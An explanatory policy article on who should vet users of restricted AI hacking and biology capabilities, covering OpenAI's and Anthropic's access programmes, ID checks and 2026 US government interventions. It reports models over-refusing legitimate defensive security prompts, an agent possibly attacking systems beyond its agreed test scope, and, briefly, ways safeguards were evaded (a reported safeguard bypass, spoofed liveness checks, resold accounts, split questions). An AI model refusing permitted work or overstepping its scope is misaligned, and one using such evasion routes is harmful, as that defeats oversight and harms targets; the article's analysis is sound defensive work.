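# Who Should Vet Users of High-Risk AI: Companies, Governments or Both

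## What vetting a user involves

User vetting means deciding, before and during use, whether a particular person or organisation may have an AI capability that could do serious harm. In 2026 it mainly concerns hacking and biology, where the most capable models can help defenders and scientists and could help attackers in much the same way. A developer restricts such a capability by withholding either a whole model or a setting in which the model refuses less. Anthropic and OpenAI, two large American developers, each run their own scheme for approving users of restricted cybersecurity capabilities, called a trusted access programme. Governments, employers and universities also have relevant information about applicants, and people disagree about how to divide the work of vetting.

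A freelance security researcher, for example, might look for flaws in file-transfer software and report them to the manufacturers for a reward. A manufacturer may doubt that a flaw matters until someone demonstrates it, so she wants a model to write a working exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. The ordinary model refuses, so she applies for access to one that will write it. Vetting her involves seven jobs, which one organisation can do alone or several can share: identity proofing, a record check, a purpose review, a decision, tying the approval to an account, monitoring, and withdrawal or appeal.

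### One application, job by job

*Identity proofing* establishes that an applicant is a real person and is who she claims to be. The *Glossary* of digital identity terms from NIST, the US government's standards agency, distinguishes two steps within it. Validation confirms that her documents are authentic and accurate and belong to a real identity, and verification confirms that the identity is hers. A stolen passport can pass validation but should fail verification. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Honest applicants can fail identity proofing too. OpenAI's list of common reasons includes expired or blurry documents and a portrait that does not match the selfie.

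A *record check* compares a person's proven identity with criminal records, sanctions lists, watchlists or similar files. A *background investigation* is a broader government inquiry into a person's history, contacts and conduct. Anthropic does not include a criminal-record certificate among the things it tells individual applicants to have ready. For the tier that allows exploit development, it asks the applying organisation to attest that it has background checks in place, which leaves the checks to the employer, but a freelancer has no employer to do them.

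*Purpose review* means judging whether the applicant has a legitimate use for the capability. The applicant describes her work and how she would use the model. In its Daybreak programme, OpenAI weighs the intended use together with identity, risk and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Purpose is harder to check than identity. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of how models refuse biological requests, recommends access for verified scientists but lists the difficulty of verifying intent among the obstacles.

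The *decision* based on these findings is to approve the request, approve less than the applicant wanted, or refuse. The freelancer can at best get less than she wanted. Under the rules Anthropic published in October 2026, individuals can apply only for the lowest of three tiers, which covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a vulnerability is real. Exploit development is in a tier for organisations. OpenAI similarly accepts individual applications for Daybreak Blue but not for the more permissive Daybreak Red. She could apply as a company, but a small testing firm with no accreditation or published credit for finding a flaw must show Anthropic, among other things, a business registration at least a year old and two testers with offensive security certificates. If she would have done no harm with the exploit-writing model, denying her access to it is a *false refusal*. Because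 the refusal follows from a rule about a class of applicants, it can happen without any reviewer assessing her.

If she does get some access, someone must then *tie the approval to an account*, so that the person who passed the checks is the person who uses the model. NIST calls this enrollment, which includes binding authenticators (the things a user presents to log in) to the account. OpenAI requires individuals to register a physical security key whose credential nobody can copy to another device. For organisations, the approval covers a named workspace or project. A hardware key stops a thief who has her password, but it does little to stop a friend from using the model if she hands over her unlocked laptop. *BioTIER* lists credential sharing among the main difficulties for tiered access in biology.

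*Usage monitoring* means that a company watches what approved users do with its model. Anthropic requires participants to let it keep their data for this purpose, but exempts some organisations. *Continuous vetting* means repeated automatic record checks on someone who already has approval. These checks could find a new fraud conviction that would probably never show up in the researcher's prompts, but usage monitoring could detect a request to break into a bank's live payment system long before it reached any file.

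The last job is *withdrawal or appeal*. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies, and a refused applicant can reapply after seven days. At OpenAI, support staff cannot override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. Reapplying differs from appealing because the same company reviews the case again, and the applicant has to guess what new evidence it wants. After a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI mistakenly removed access from some individual accounts. It apologised and invited the holders to reapply, but did not promise that they would regain access.

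### Why check the person at all

Vetting users takes a lot of work, but a developer often can't replace it by training the model to judge each request on its content, because the content doesn't show what the user intends. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user may want to repair the code, or may have stolen it and want to break into the system that runs it.

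*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) bases its general argument on requests in a grey zone between plainly harmless and plainly harmful, where the harm depends on who is asking and why. One example is a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, and so does someone who wants to alter a virus so that it escapes immunity. A model given only the words must treat the two alike, so it either refuses and fails the researcher (an over-refusal) or answers and helps the attacker (an under-refusal). An attacker can also split a forbidden question into ordinary-looking ones and combine the answers. Asking users to explain their purpose in the chat doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can type the same explanation as a researcher.

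Measurements on real requests support the claim that models refuse legitimate work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 2,390 prompts from a US student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every request had a legitimate purpose. The models refused, deflected or watered down 12.2% of them. The rate was 30.5% for prompts containing a word such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% for the rest. Prompts in which students stated their authorisation, for instance by saying they were on the defending team, were refused more often than those without such a statement (21.8% against 11.6%). When the researchers reworded these prompts to remove the statement, the rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%, though part of the original gap could reflect harder tasks.

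That experiment tested models from 2024, so its percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The authorisation result should worry designers most. Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned to read claims of authorisation as attempts to trick them. That reading has some basis, since attackers do make such claims falsely, and a model can't tell from the conversation alone whether a claim is true.

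Wybitul proposes establishing the facts about a user outside the conversation. The developer sorts outputs into categories and decides what verification each requires. In the paper's example, basic biology requires none, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an ID check, and details about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. When the model begins an answer in a protected category, the system checks whether the user has the right credential.

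The argument is stronger for reducing over-refusals than for reducing under-refusals. Verification can reduce over-refusals without leaving any user worse off, because the developer can ask for it only where the model would otherwise have refused. Reducing under-refusals means requiring verification for answers that people now get freely. Wybitul estimated the effect of this for biology from a large sample of conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Requiring verification for every query about the biology of pathogens, far more than anyone would need to restrict, would have affected 0.85% of the conversations. The proposal is conceptual, and Wybitul ran no trial of it. Wybitul assumes that developers can make verification strict enough to deter nearly all adversaries, and much of the disagreement over who should do the vetting depends on whether that is true.

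A developer that cannot treat users differently has to release a dual-use capability to everyone or to no one (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026). Vetting makes an intermediate policy possible, though it suits only some capabilities. *Asymmetry by Design*, from the US policy institute IAPS, describes a range of policies for cyber tools, from promoting lower-risk ones to everyone, through managed distribution, to denying the riskiest by default to all but selected defenders. Vetting does not replace other safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan against misuse, which combines restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted groups and uses with monitoring, training the model to refuse, and protection against theft.

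One objection to vetting is that a determined attacker can use another model that nobody guards. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt accept much of this in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*. They cite estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by three to seven months, and they expect the capabilities to spread. But they argue that restricting access gives defenders time to prepare. On that view, a vetting scheme defeats its purpose if it keeps defenders waiting for months.

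### How many harmless people a check turns away

A check's performance depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of all applicants who intend harm. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees of US security agencies, 20 of them serious violators. A lie detector test set to catch 16 of the 20 would also flag about 1,600 of the 9,980 innocent employees.

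Let *b* be the base rate, meaning the share of people checked who are harmful. Let *s* be the share of harmful people whom the check flags, and *f* the share of harmless people whom it flags. The chance that a flagged person is harmful is then *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). With *b* = 0.002, *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.16, that chance is about 1%. If one person in ten were harmful, it would be more than a third with the same check. A stricter threshold misses fewer harmful people but flags more harmless ones, so reducing both errors requires a more accurate check.

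These figures do not transfer directly to AI applicants. The Council assumed a test more accurate than it believed the polygraph to be, and a company's review may do better or worse. But the arithmetic applies to any check of similar accuracy, and the Council notes that screeners never know the true base rate, only rough bounds on it. The rate also depends on the offence. The Council thought that leaking to an unauthorised person was probably far more common than spying. Among applicants for an exploit-writing model, people who would take a security test further than the client allowed very likely outnumber those who plan extortion, and a single threshold will not suit both groups.

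### Who knows what

Accuracy depends on information, and the information about any one applicant lies in several places.

| Party | What it sees | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Prompts, payments, devices and behaviour on its service | Official files; knowledge of the person's job |
| Government | Criminal, immigration and intelligence records | The person's prompts; the details of their daily work |
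| Employer or university | What the person works on | Intelligence files; prompts from a private account |

No party sees all three. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out that developers design their programmes without a full view of who is attacking whom, while the US government has classified intelligence. Information is also divided when the question is about a single applicant. If the freelance researcher asks for an exploit against a hospital's remote-access system, the company sees the request, and the police may know of an old conviction for extortion. The hospital knows whether it hired her to test that system, but neither of the others can tell from their own data. For a freelancer, the third row of the table is often nearly empty, which may partly explain why both companies limit their more permissive tiers to organisations.

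Most proposals for combining these parties fall under one of four broad arrangements:

- Company alone: the developer sets the criteria, runs the checks and decides.
- Government alone: a state body decides whom the developer may serve, as when the US Commerce Secretary barred Anthropic in June 2026 from providing two models to foreign persons, an episode that the America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights* recounts.
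- Government rules applied by companies: the law sets the duty and firms do the checking, as under the US bank rule, cited in *How to Count AIs* (2026), that a bank's procedures must support a reasonable belief about each customer's true identity.
- Vouching by institutions: an employer, university or professional body answers for the applicant, and the developer relies on its word.

In practice, schemes combine these approaches. Anthropic decides on its lower tiers by itself and relies on employers for background checks in the middle tier. It reviews every application for the highest tier jointly with the US government. That tier covers attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers.

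## How AI companies check users now

OpenAI takes applications for its restricted cybersecurity capabilities from both individuals and organisations. Anthropic first chose a few dozen organisations itself and did not open applications for its strongest models until October 2026.

### OpenAI's programme, from pilot to Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for security work. OpenAI used automated monitors to detect suspicious activity on that model, and warned that they might also affect honest security professionals. The pilot let those professionals identify themselves. Teams that wanted an even more permissive model could only express interest in an invitation-only scheme.

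In April OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that refuses fewer requests, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its access programme. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets them. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) listed large banks and security vendors among the first participants. OpenAI also gave the model to government testers in the US and the UK. In August it divided the programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers, Blue and Red.

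A user may first learn of the programme when a request is refused. In one example from OpenAI, someone without approval asks for a working demonstration of a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Either OpenAI flags the chat as a possible cybersecurity risk and directs the user to the application page, or the model declines and offers safer help, such as a scanner that finds affected versions.

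Before an individual can start identity verification, the application page checks that they have a paid plan, a physical security key and a setting called Advanced Account Security turned on. Persona, an outside verification firm, then handles the identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that this check includes a government ID, know-your-customer checks (a banking term for identifying customers and assessing their risk) and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. OpenAI may also ask what defensive work the applicant plans to do and in which workspace.

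When a company applies to OpenAI for access, any employee can start the application, but an administrator must approve and submit it. OpenAI may then verify the organisation as a whole instead of checking each person's ID. A large contract does not guarantee approval.

An applicant who fails can still use ordinary ChatGPT with its standard safeguards, and may get another attempt. OpenAI does not accept anyone under 18 or offer Daybreak in every region. It can also withdraw approval from an approved individual who turns off Advanced Account Security or no longer has a qualifying key on their account. After fixing the problem, that person has to verify their identity again and reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

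### What each tier unlocks

The tier determines on which models a user meets fewer refusals. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI set the levels as follows.

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the workspace also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
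| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Individuals can apply only for Blue, so with a few exceptions they face the standard safeguards on all of OpenAI's newest general models. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cyber capability, the top level of its risk framework. OpenAI says it is working to reduce refusals on Astra for Blue users. For now, individuals with a government ID and a hardware key get fewer refusals only on less capable models, and users need an organisation's backing to get fewer refusals on the others.

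The tiers differ greatly in how much offensive work they allow. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a company test made up of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them without approval and 2.0% with Blue approval. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which requires Red approval, completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for its predecessor.

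Blue makes so little difference here because it removes only the filters OpenAI runs around the model to block some requests. The model itself is still trained to refuse others, so OpenAI trained a separate model for Red. The test is OpenAI's own and covers only advanced requests, so it doesn't measure how much Blue helps with the ordinary defensive work it is meant for. But it does show that the most important decision for security is whether to approve an organisation for Red.

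OpenAI added a further step on 5 November with GPT-6 Cyber. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that OpenAI at first limited the model to a small number of approved customers because of the harm it could do if misused. An organisation with Red approval must apply again for this model, and OpenAI verifies its security setup before turning the model on. Requests through the programming interface must also come from internet addresses on an agreed list.

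### What an ID check by phone can establish

Anthropic also uses Persona, so applicants to either company go through similar steps. The user photographs an identity document and takes a live selfie, and Persona checks both, according to Mobile ID World's *Anthropic Adds Mobile ID Verification for Claude via Persona*.

The document check tests whether the document is genuine. Software reads the printed details, compares them with the coded lines at the bottom of a passport, and checks for a wrong layout or an altered portrait. A very good forgery can pass, and so can a real passport obtained under a false name. Anthropic accepts only a physical document and rejects photocopies, screenshots and digital driving licences, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*.

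The selfie match checks whether the applicant is the person in the ID photo. A face-recognition model converts each picture into a list of numbers and measures how close the two lists are. If they are closer than a set threshold, the system treats the faces as the same person's. A stricter threshold lets in fewer lookalikes but rejects some people who have aged since their passport photo was taken.

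Liveness detection is meant to stop a thief who has a victim's passport and a photo of the victim. The software checks for signs that a real person is in front of the camera, such as depth or a natural response to a prompt to turn their head. Attackers try to defeat it by holding up a mask or a screen. They can also bypass the camera and feed fabricated video straight into the app, which is harder to detect from the image alone because it has no paper edges or screen glare.

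NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines, which the agency revised in 2025, define three levels of assurance for identity proofing:

- Level 1 establishes that the claimed identity exists and gives some assurance that it belongs to the applicant.
- Level 2 requires more evidence, and stricter checks of both the evidence and the applicant's link to it.
- Level 3 adds an on-site session with a trained agent, who must also collect a biometric such as a face image or fingerprint.

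A check that someone completes at home on a phone therefore can't reach level 3, however good the software is. A passport photo and a selfie are common steps at level 2, but a process that includes them doesn't necessarily meet that level, since the guidelines also set requirements for the evidence and the accuracy of the matching. None of the three levels checks what the applicant wants the model for, so a criminal with a valid passport in his own name can pass them all.

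After the ID check, the physical key that OpenAI requires of individuals protects the account at each login. It uses a passkey, which is a pair of linked cryptographic keys. OpenAI holds the public key, and the physical device holds the private key and uses it to sign a new challenge each time the user logs in. The signature works only for the real site's address, so a fake login page collects nothing useful. At registration, the device also sends signed information about its model, which lets OpenAI reject a passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager.

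OpenAI announced that this rule would apply to individuals from 1 September 2026, and eventually gave existing users until 1 October to comply. Organisations could instead attest that their own sign-in system resists phishing, an option OpenAI offered under the earlier version of the scheme. The rule has drawbacks for honest users. Someone who can no longer sign in needs a saved recovery key and then has to wait 48 hours, and someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

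NIST grades logins separately from identity proofing, and its top login grade also requires a phishing-resistant credential with a private key that nobody can export. OpenAI's login rule is strict by that standard, but it protects whoever passed the ID check, even an impostor.

### Anthropic: chosen partners first, applications later

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and judged its hacking ability too dangerous for public release. It gave the model to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. The 11 founding partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*.

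Vetting is easier when an AI company picks its partners by hand. Microsoft's identity, for example, is already known, and its reason for wanting to fix Windows is obvious. But this approach disadvantages organisations that the company would not think of first. Just Security lists schools, hospitals and utilities, which often run old systems and can't afford strong defences.

By June, after two months of lobbying by organisations that wanted access, Anthropic had widened it to more than 200 companies and governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. Axios also noted that selective access lets both developers make money from models they consider too risky to sell openly. That gives them a reason unrelated to safety to admit large customers. Anthropic was not entirely free to choose who got access, since the US administration had reportedly fought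 an earlier plan to add 70 organisations.

In the same month, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of this class of model for the general public. Its safeguards divert some high-risk requests to an older model. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic's vetting therefore now largely determines which safeguards apply to a model that anyone can use in some form.

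Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program at first offered a single level of access and covered only the company's less capable Opus and Sonnet models. In August, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* promised to add Mythos-class models, and October's three-tier scheme included them. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for the lowest tier in two days and for the middle tier in two weeks, though high demand has slowed decisions on the middle tier. It sets no target for the highest. While applicants wait, Anthropic grants them any lower tier they qualify for. Two days is enough time to check documents and follow links to public evidence, but not for anything like a background investigation.

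Researchers can apply for advanced biology capabilities on Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's separate Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval for cybersecurity doesn't remove the biology safeguards, so an organisation that needs both types of access has to apply to both programs.

Anthropic also checks some people who never applied for a restricted capability. TechRadar reported the start of these checks in April 2026. A user may have to show ID to use certain functions or as part of what Anthropic calls routine platform integrity checks. Persona, rather than Anthropic, stores the images. Anyone who fails can retake the photos several times and then contact Anthropic through a form.

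Customers who buy a model through a cloud company still need the developer's approval. For example, Google sells access to Claude, but a customer who wants reduced cyber safeguards must link the project to an Anthropic account, apply to Anthropic and turn on data sharing with it. Amazon's customers likewise need OpenAI's approval for Daybreak.

The published totals count only the people and organisations a company admitted. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak by September, but it gives no number of applications, refusals or bans. The figure of 200 for Mythos also covers only those admitted. Outsiders cannot work out from either total what share of applicants a company rejects, or how many of those rejections were false refusals. To make both known, a company would have to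 publish the number of applications and follow up a sample of the people it refused.

### What companies learn by watching use

A company's main advantage over a government is that it can monitor usage as it happens. It can see what an approved user is asking for and stop the answer before it is complete.

Monitoring every conversation closely would be slow and expensive, so companies use layers of checks. According to the security vendor NeuralTrust's summary of OpenAI's safety report on the GPT-5.6 models, a fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on hacking or biology. A slower model, trained to reason about the rules, then judges whether a reply breaks them and blocks it if so. On two of the three models, OpenAI also monitors activations, the numbers the network computes as it produces text, and pauses the reply if they resemble a harmful pattern. OpenAI can also act against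 the user.

Vetted users are harder to monitor than ordinary ones. A penetration tester writes exploits and breaks into systems all day, so a filter that looks for attacks will go off constantly. It is more useful to check whether the work matches what the company approved. If a firm said it would test its own payment software and its staff start probing a hospital, the mismatch is informative even though both requests look like attacks. This check works only if someone recorded the approved purpose in enough detail to compare, which is a reason for the same body to review purposes and monitor use, or at least for the reviewer to pass the file to whoever does the monitoring.

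Monitoring also depends on keeping the data. Anthropic stores Mythos prompts and replies for 30 days by default. A filter can check a reply as the model writes it, but detecting an attack spread over two weeks of harmless-looking questions requires stored records. Many companies don't want a supplier to hold records of flaws in their systems. Eligible customers who were already exempt from this storage remain exempt for Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic plans a compromise in which the records stay on the customer's infrastructure and automated monitoring runs there.

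Anthropic's programme requires by default that people can review what automated systems flag, but Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support this. So for now, Anthropic offers the programme on Bedrock only to organisations exempt from data retention.

In 2025, Anthropic exposed an espionage campaign in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. Because the hackers were using its own product, Anthropic was better placed to notice them than any agency that checks names against a list. But according to Just Security, they had already succeeded in a handful of intrusions, so monitoring limited the damage at best. An ID check at the start might have deterred some attackers, though a state can supply its hackers with convincing papers.

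### How approved access can still go wrong

In *Request Daybreak Access*, its application form for organisations, OpenAI warns that it does not expect the checks to prevent all misuse. Some of the remaining risk comes from approved users lending or selling their accounts. A seller can send the buyer both the password and the hardware key. A company might notice a new device, a new country or a sudden change in the kind of work, and it could ask for a new selfie at unpredictable times. These measures would not stop a seller who stays involved and takes the selfies.

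Approving organisations raises a related problem, because the AI company does not examine every employee. At Anthropic, an administrator can add people after approval without a new application. In the two higher tiers, the administrator can add only members of the team named in the application, and the total is capped at 75 users in the middle tier and 25 in the highest. Administrators count towards the limit in Anthropic's developer console, and if an organisation exceeds it there, Anthropic switches off access for all of its workspaces until the number falls. The lowest tier has no default limit, and on Anthropic's Team plan approval extends to everyone in the organisation. The caps reduce the number of people an employer must vouch for, but a large bank may still know little about a contractor who joined last month.

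Consultancies and security vendors in OpenAI's partner programme can use Daybreak models on a client's behalf, but access to the model stays with the partner, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). Anthropic requires separate approval for each service that an approved firm offers to clients, and does not yet accept products that let clients prompt the model themselves. These rules stop people the developer hasn't checked from using the model directly, but leave the partner to check whether a client owns the system it wants tested.

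Even when the user is honest, an AI agent with few restrictions can cause harm by going beyond its instructions, for instance by attacking a system outside the agreed test. OpenAI lists such misalignment beside misuse among the risks of reduced safeguards. It encourages customers to have a second automated system review risky actions before they run. It also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that researchers set, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Vetting users does little to prevent this kind of harm unless the company also checks that the customer can contain the agent.

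In the spring of 2026, Just Security reported that a group had gained unauthorised access to Mythos, a restricted model, through one of Anthropic's vendors. It did not name the group or describe what the group did with the model. Stricter checks on applicants would not have prevented this, so vetting needs to cover staff at contractors and cloud providers who can reach the model, as well as customers who apply to use it. An outside body that only checks identities or records does not need access to the model, so giving it that job would not open another route of this kind.

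## How the US government came to choose AI customers in 2026

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI largely decided for themselves which customers could use their restricted models. That month the US government began to take part in those decisions, first through an executive order, then an export control on two Anthropic models, and then a request to OpenAI. In each case officials dealt with organisations, and nothing the government or the companies have published suggests that officials ran background checks on individual users.

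### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. In Section 3, the part that matters for access, he told officials to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. Officials share the results with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not know in advance whether its next model will qualify.

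A developer can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model "for a period of up to 30 days" before releasing it to other trusted partners (organisations chosen for early access). Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

The developer can also "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners". That phrase is the basis for the government's role in choosing customers. The selection is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but the order contains no criteria for judging candidates and no rule for cases where the company wants a customer and the government doesn't. A separate section directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including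 covered models where appropriate. A company picking partners by hand tends to miss organisations like these.

Section 3 ends with the provision that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This limits only what officials may do under Section 3. They kept their powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

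### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of chosen partners. At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring every foreign national from both models unless the department granted a licence. Anthropic explained that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the ban included foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign staff.

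Officials acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published in Dawn. Anthropic thought the flaw too minor to justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

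The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic switched them off worldwide within hours because the order took effect at once and the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It had started asking some users for ID in April, but many had never shown it a document, and a driving licence usually doesn't show nationality. Restricting Mythos 5 to American firms would not have worked either, since large American firms employ foreigners. To obey such an order without a total shutdown, a company would need to have recorded every user's nationality beforehand. It would be collecting all that data for a crude test that would allow an American extortionist to use the models but exclude a Canadian hospital's security team.

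The legal basis is disputed. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the document as an "is-informed letter", which the Commerce Department uses to notify a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Lutnick cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and the export regulations let the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The department has often sent such letters to chip exporters about specific customers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

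The main legal doubt is whether using a model over the internet is an export. A Fable 5 customer sends text to Anthropic's computers and gets text back, but never receives the model. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to software, without a transfer of technology or source code, is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, and Mayer Brown reads this as implying that the department didn't already have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers.

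The government restored access in stages. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June that dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The list included more than 100 US companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). That was a large cut from the roughly 200 firms that had access to Mythos earlier in the month, as reported in Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

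On 30 June the department lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. The government still had a say over customers after that. Anthropic announced that it was still coordinating with officials on restoring access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, both domestic and foreign. The department could also reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*.

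Anthropic trained a new filter to block the reported technique, though the filter also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the safeguards and judged them very strong. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to future models and quicker reports of new flaws. None of the changes Anthropic described concerned who its users were. The department had restricted people by nationality in response to a weakness in a model's safeguards, and it lifted the restriction after the safeguards changed.

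### GPT-5.6 and the list of names

While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports the request and describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On 26 June, the day of the second Anthropic letter, OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 organisations.

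OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan that it shared customer names with the government and received feedback on them (*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that the administration decided case by case, but TechSpot, which published the article, could not establish what made a customer eligible. OpenAI expected the list to grow the following week. Neither OpenAI nor the government has published how long the government took to respond, what officials considered, or how many names they objected to.

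This division of labour has some logic, since the government may know things about a customer that the company can't find out. In a possible example from the Mythos programme, officials worried that Anthropic had given access to a partner too closely linked to China, a South Korean telecommunications provider, according to Semafor. But it isn't clear whether officials compared OpenAI's names with intelligence files or just approved the companies they recognised. Both methods would produce similar lists if every candidate was a household name, but only checking intelligence files would add much to what OpenAI already knew.

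OpenAI complied with the request but objected to it. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it argued that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, companies, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It called the preview a short-term step and the strongest path to a wide release within weeks. It also used milder language than the press, saying that the partners' participation had been "shared with the government", which could equally mean that the government was notified or that it gave approval.

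CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that the model would be generally available two days later, which a source described to Axios as a green light from the administration. A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official cited the June order's bar on licensing and said the timing and scope of a release are entirely up to the companies. GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

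The official has a point about the law, since nobody involved has cited a statute that required OpenAI to clear GPT-5.6 or its customers with the government, and OpenAI called the step voluntary. But OpenAI could see what might follow a refusal. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. The Commerce Department then forced it off the market. Fear of similar treatment can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before the Anthropic directive. Still, a request from a government that has just shut down a competitor's product is hard to treat as optional. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result an "informal" licensing regime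 without consistent rules.

### The framework that the White House did not publish

Trump had given officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework with developers. On 3 August the White House announced that it was complete, and the next day it went through the details with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, but it did not publish the text. The June order classifies the hacking test but not the framework itself. When Axios raised this for *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, an official replied that being unclassified didn't mean the White House would broadcast the framework to everyone.

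Outsiders know about the framework through leaks. It reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a person familiar with the briefing who said the framework does not clearly define either condition. Developers hand over a version close to launch for up to 30 days, and officials from several agencies review it in a high-security environment that logs all access.

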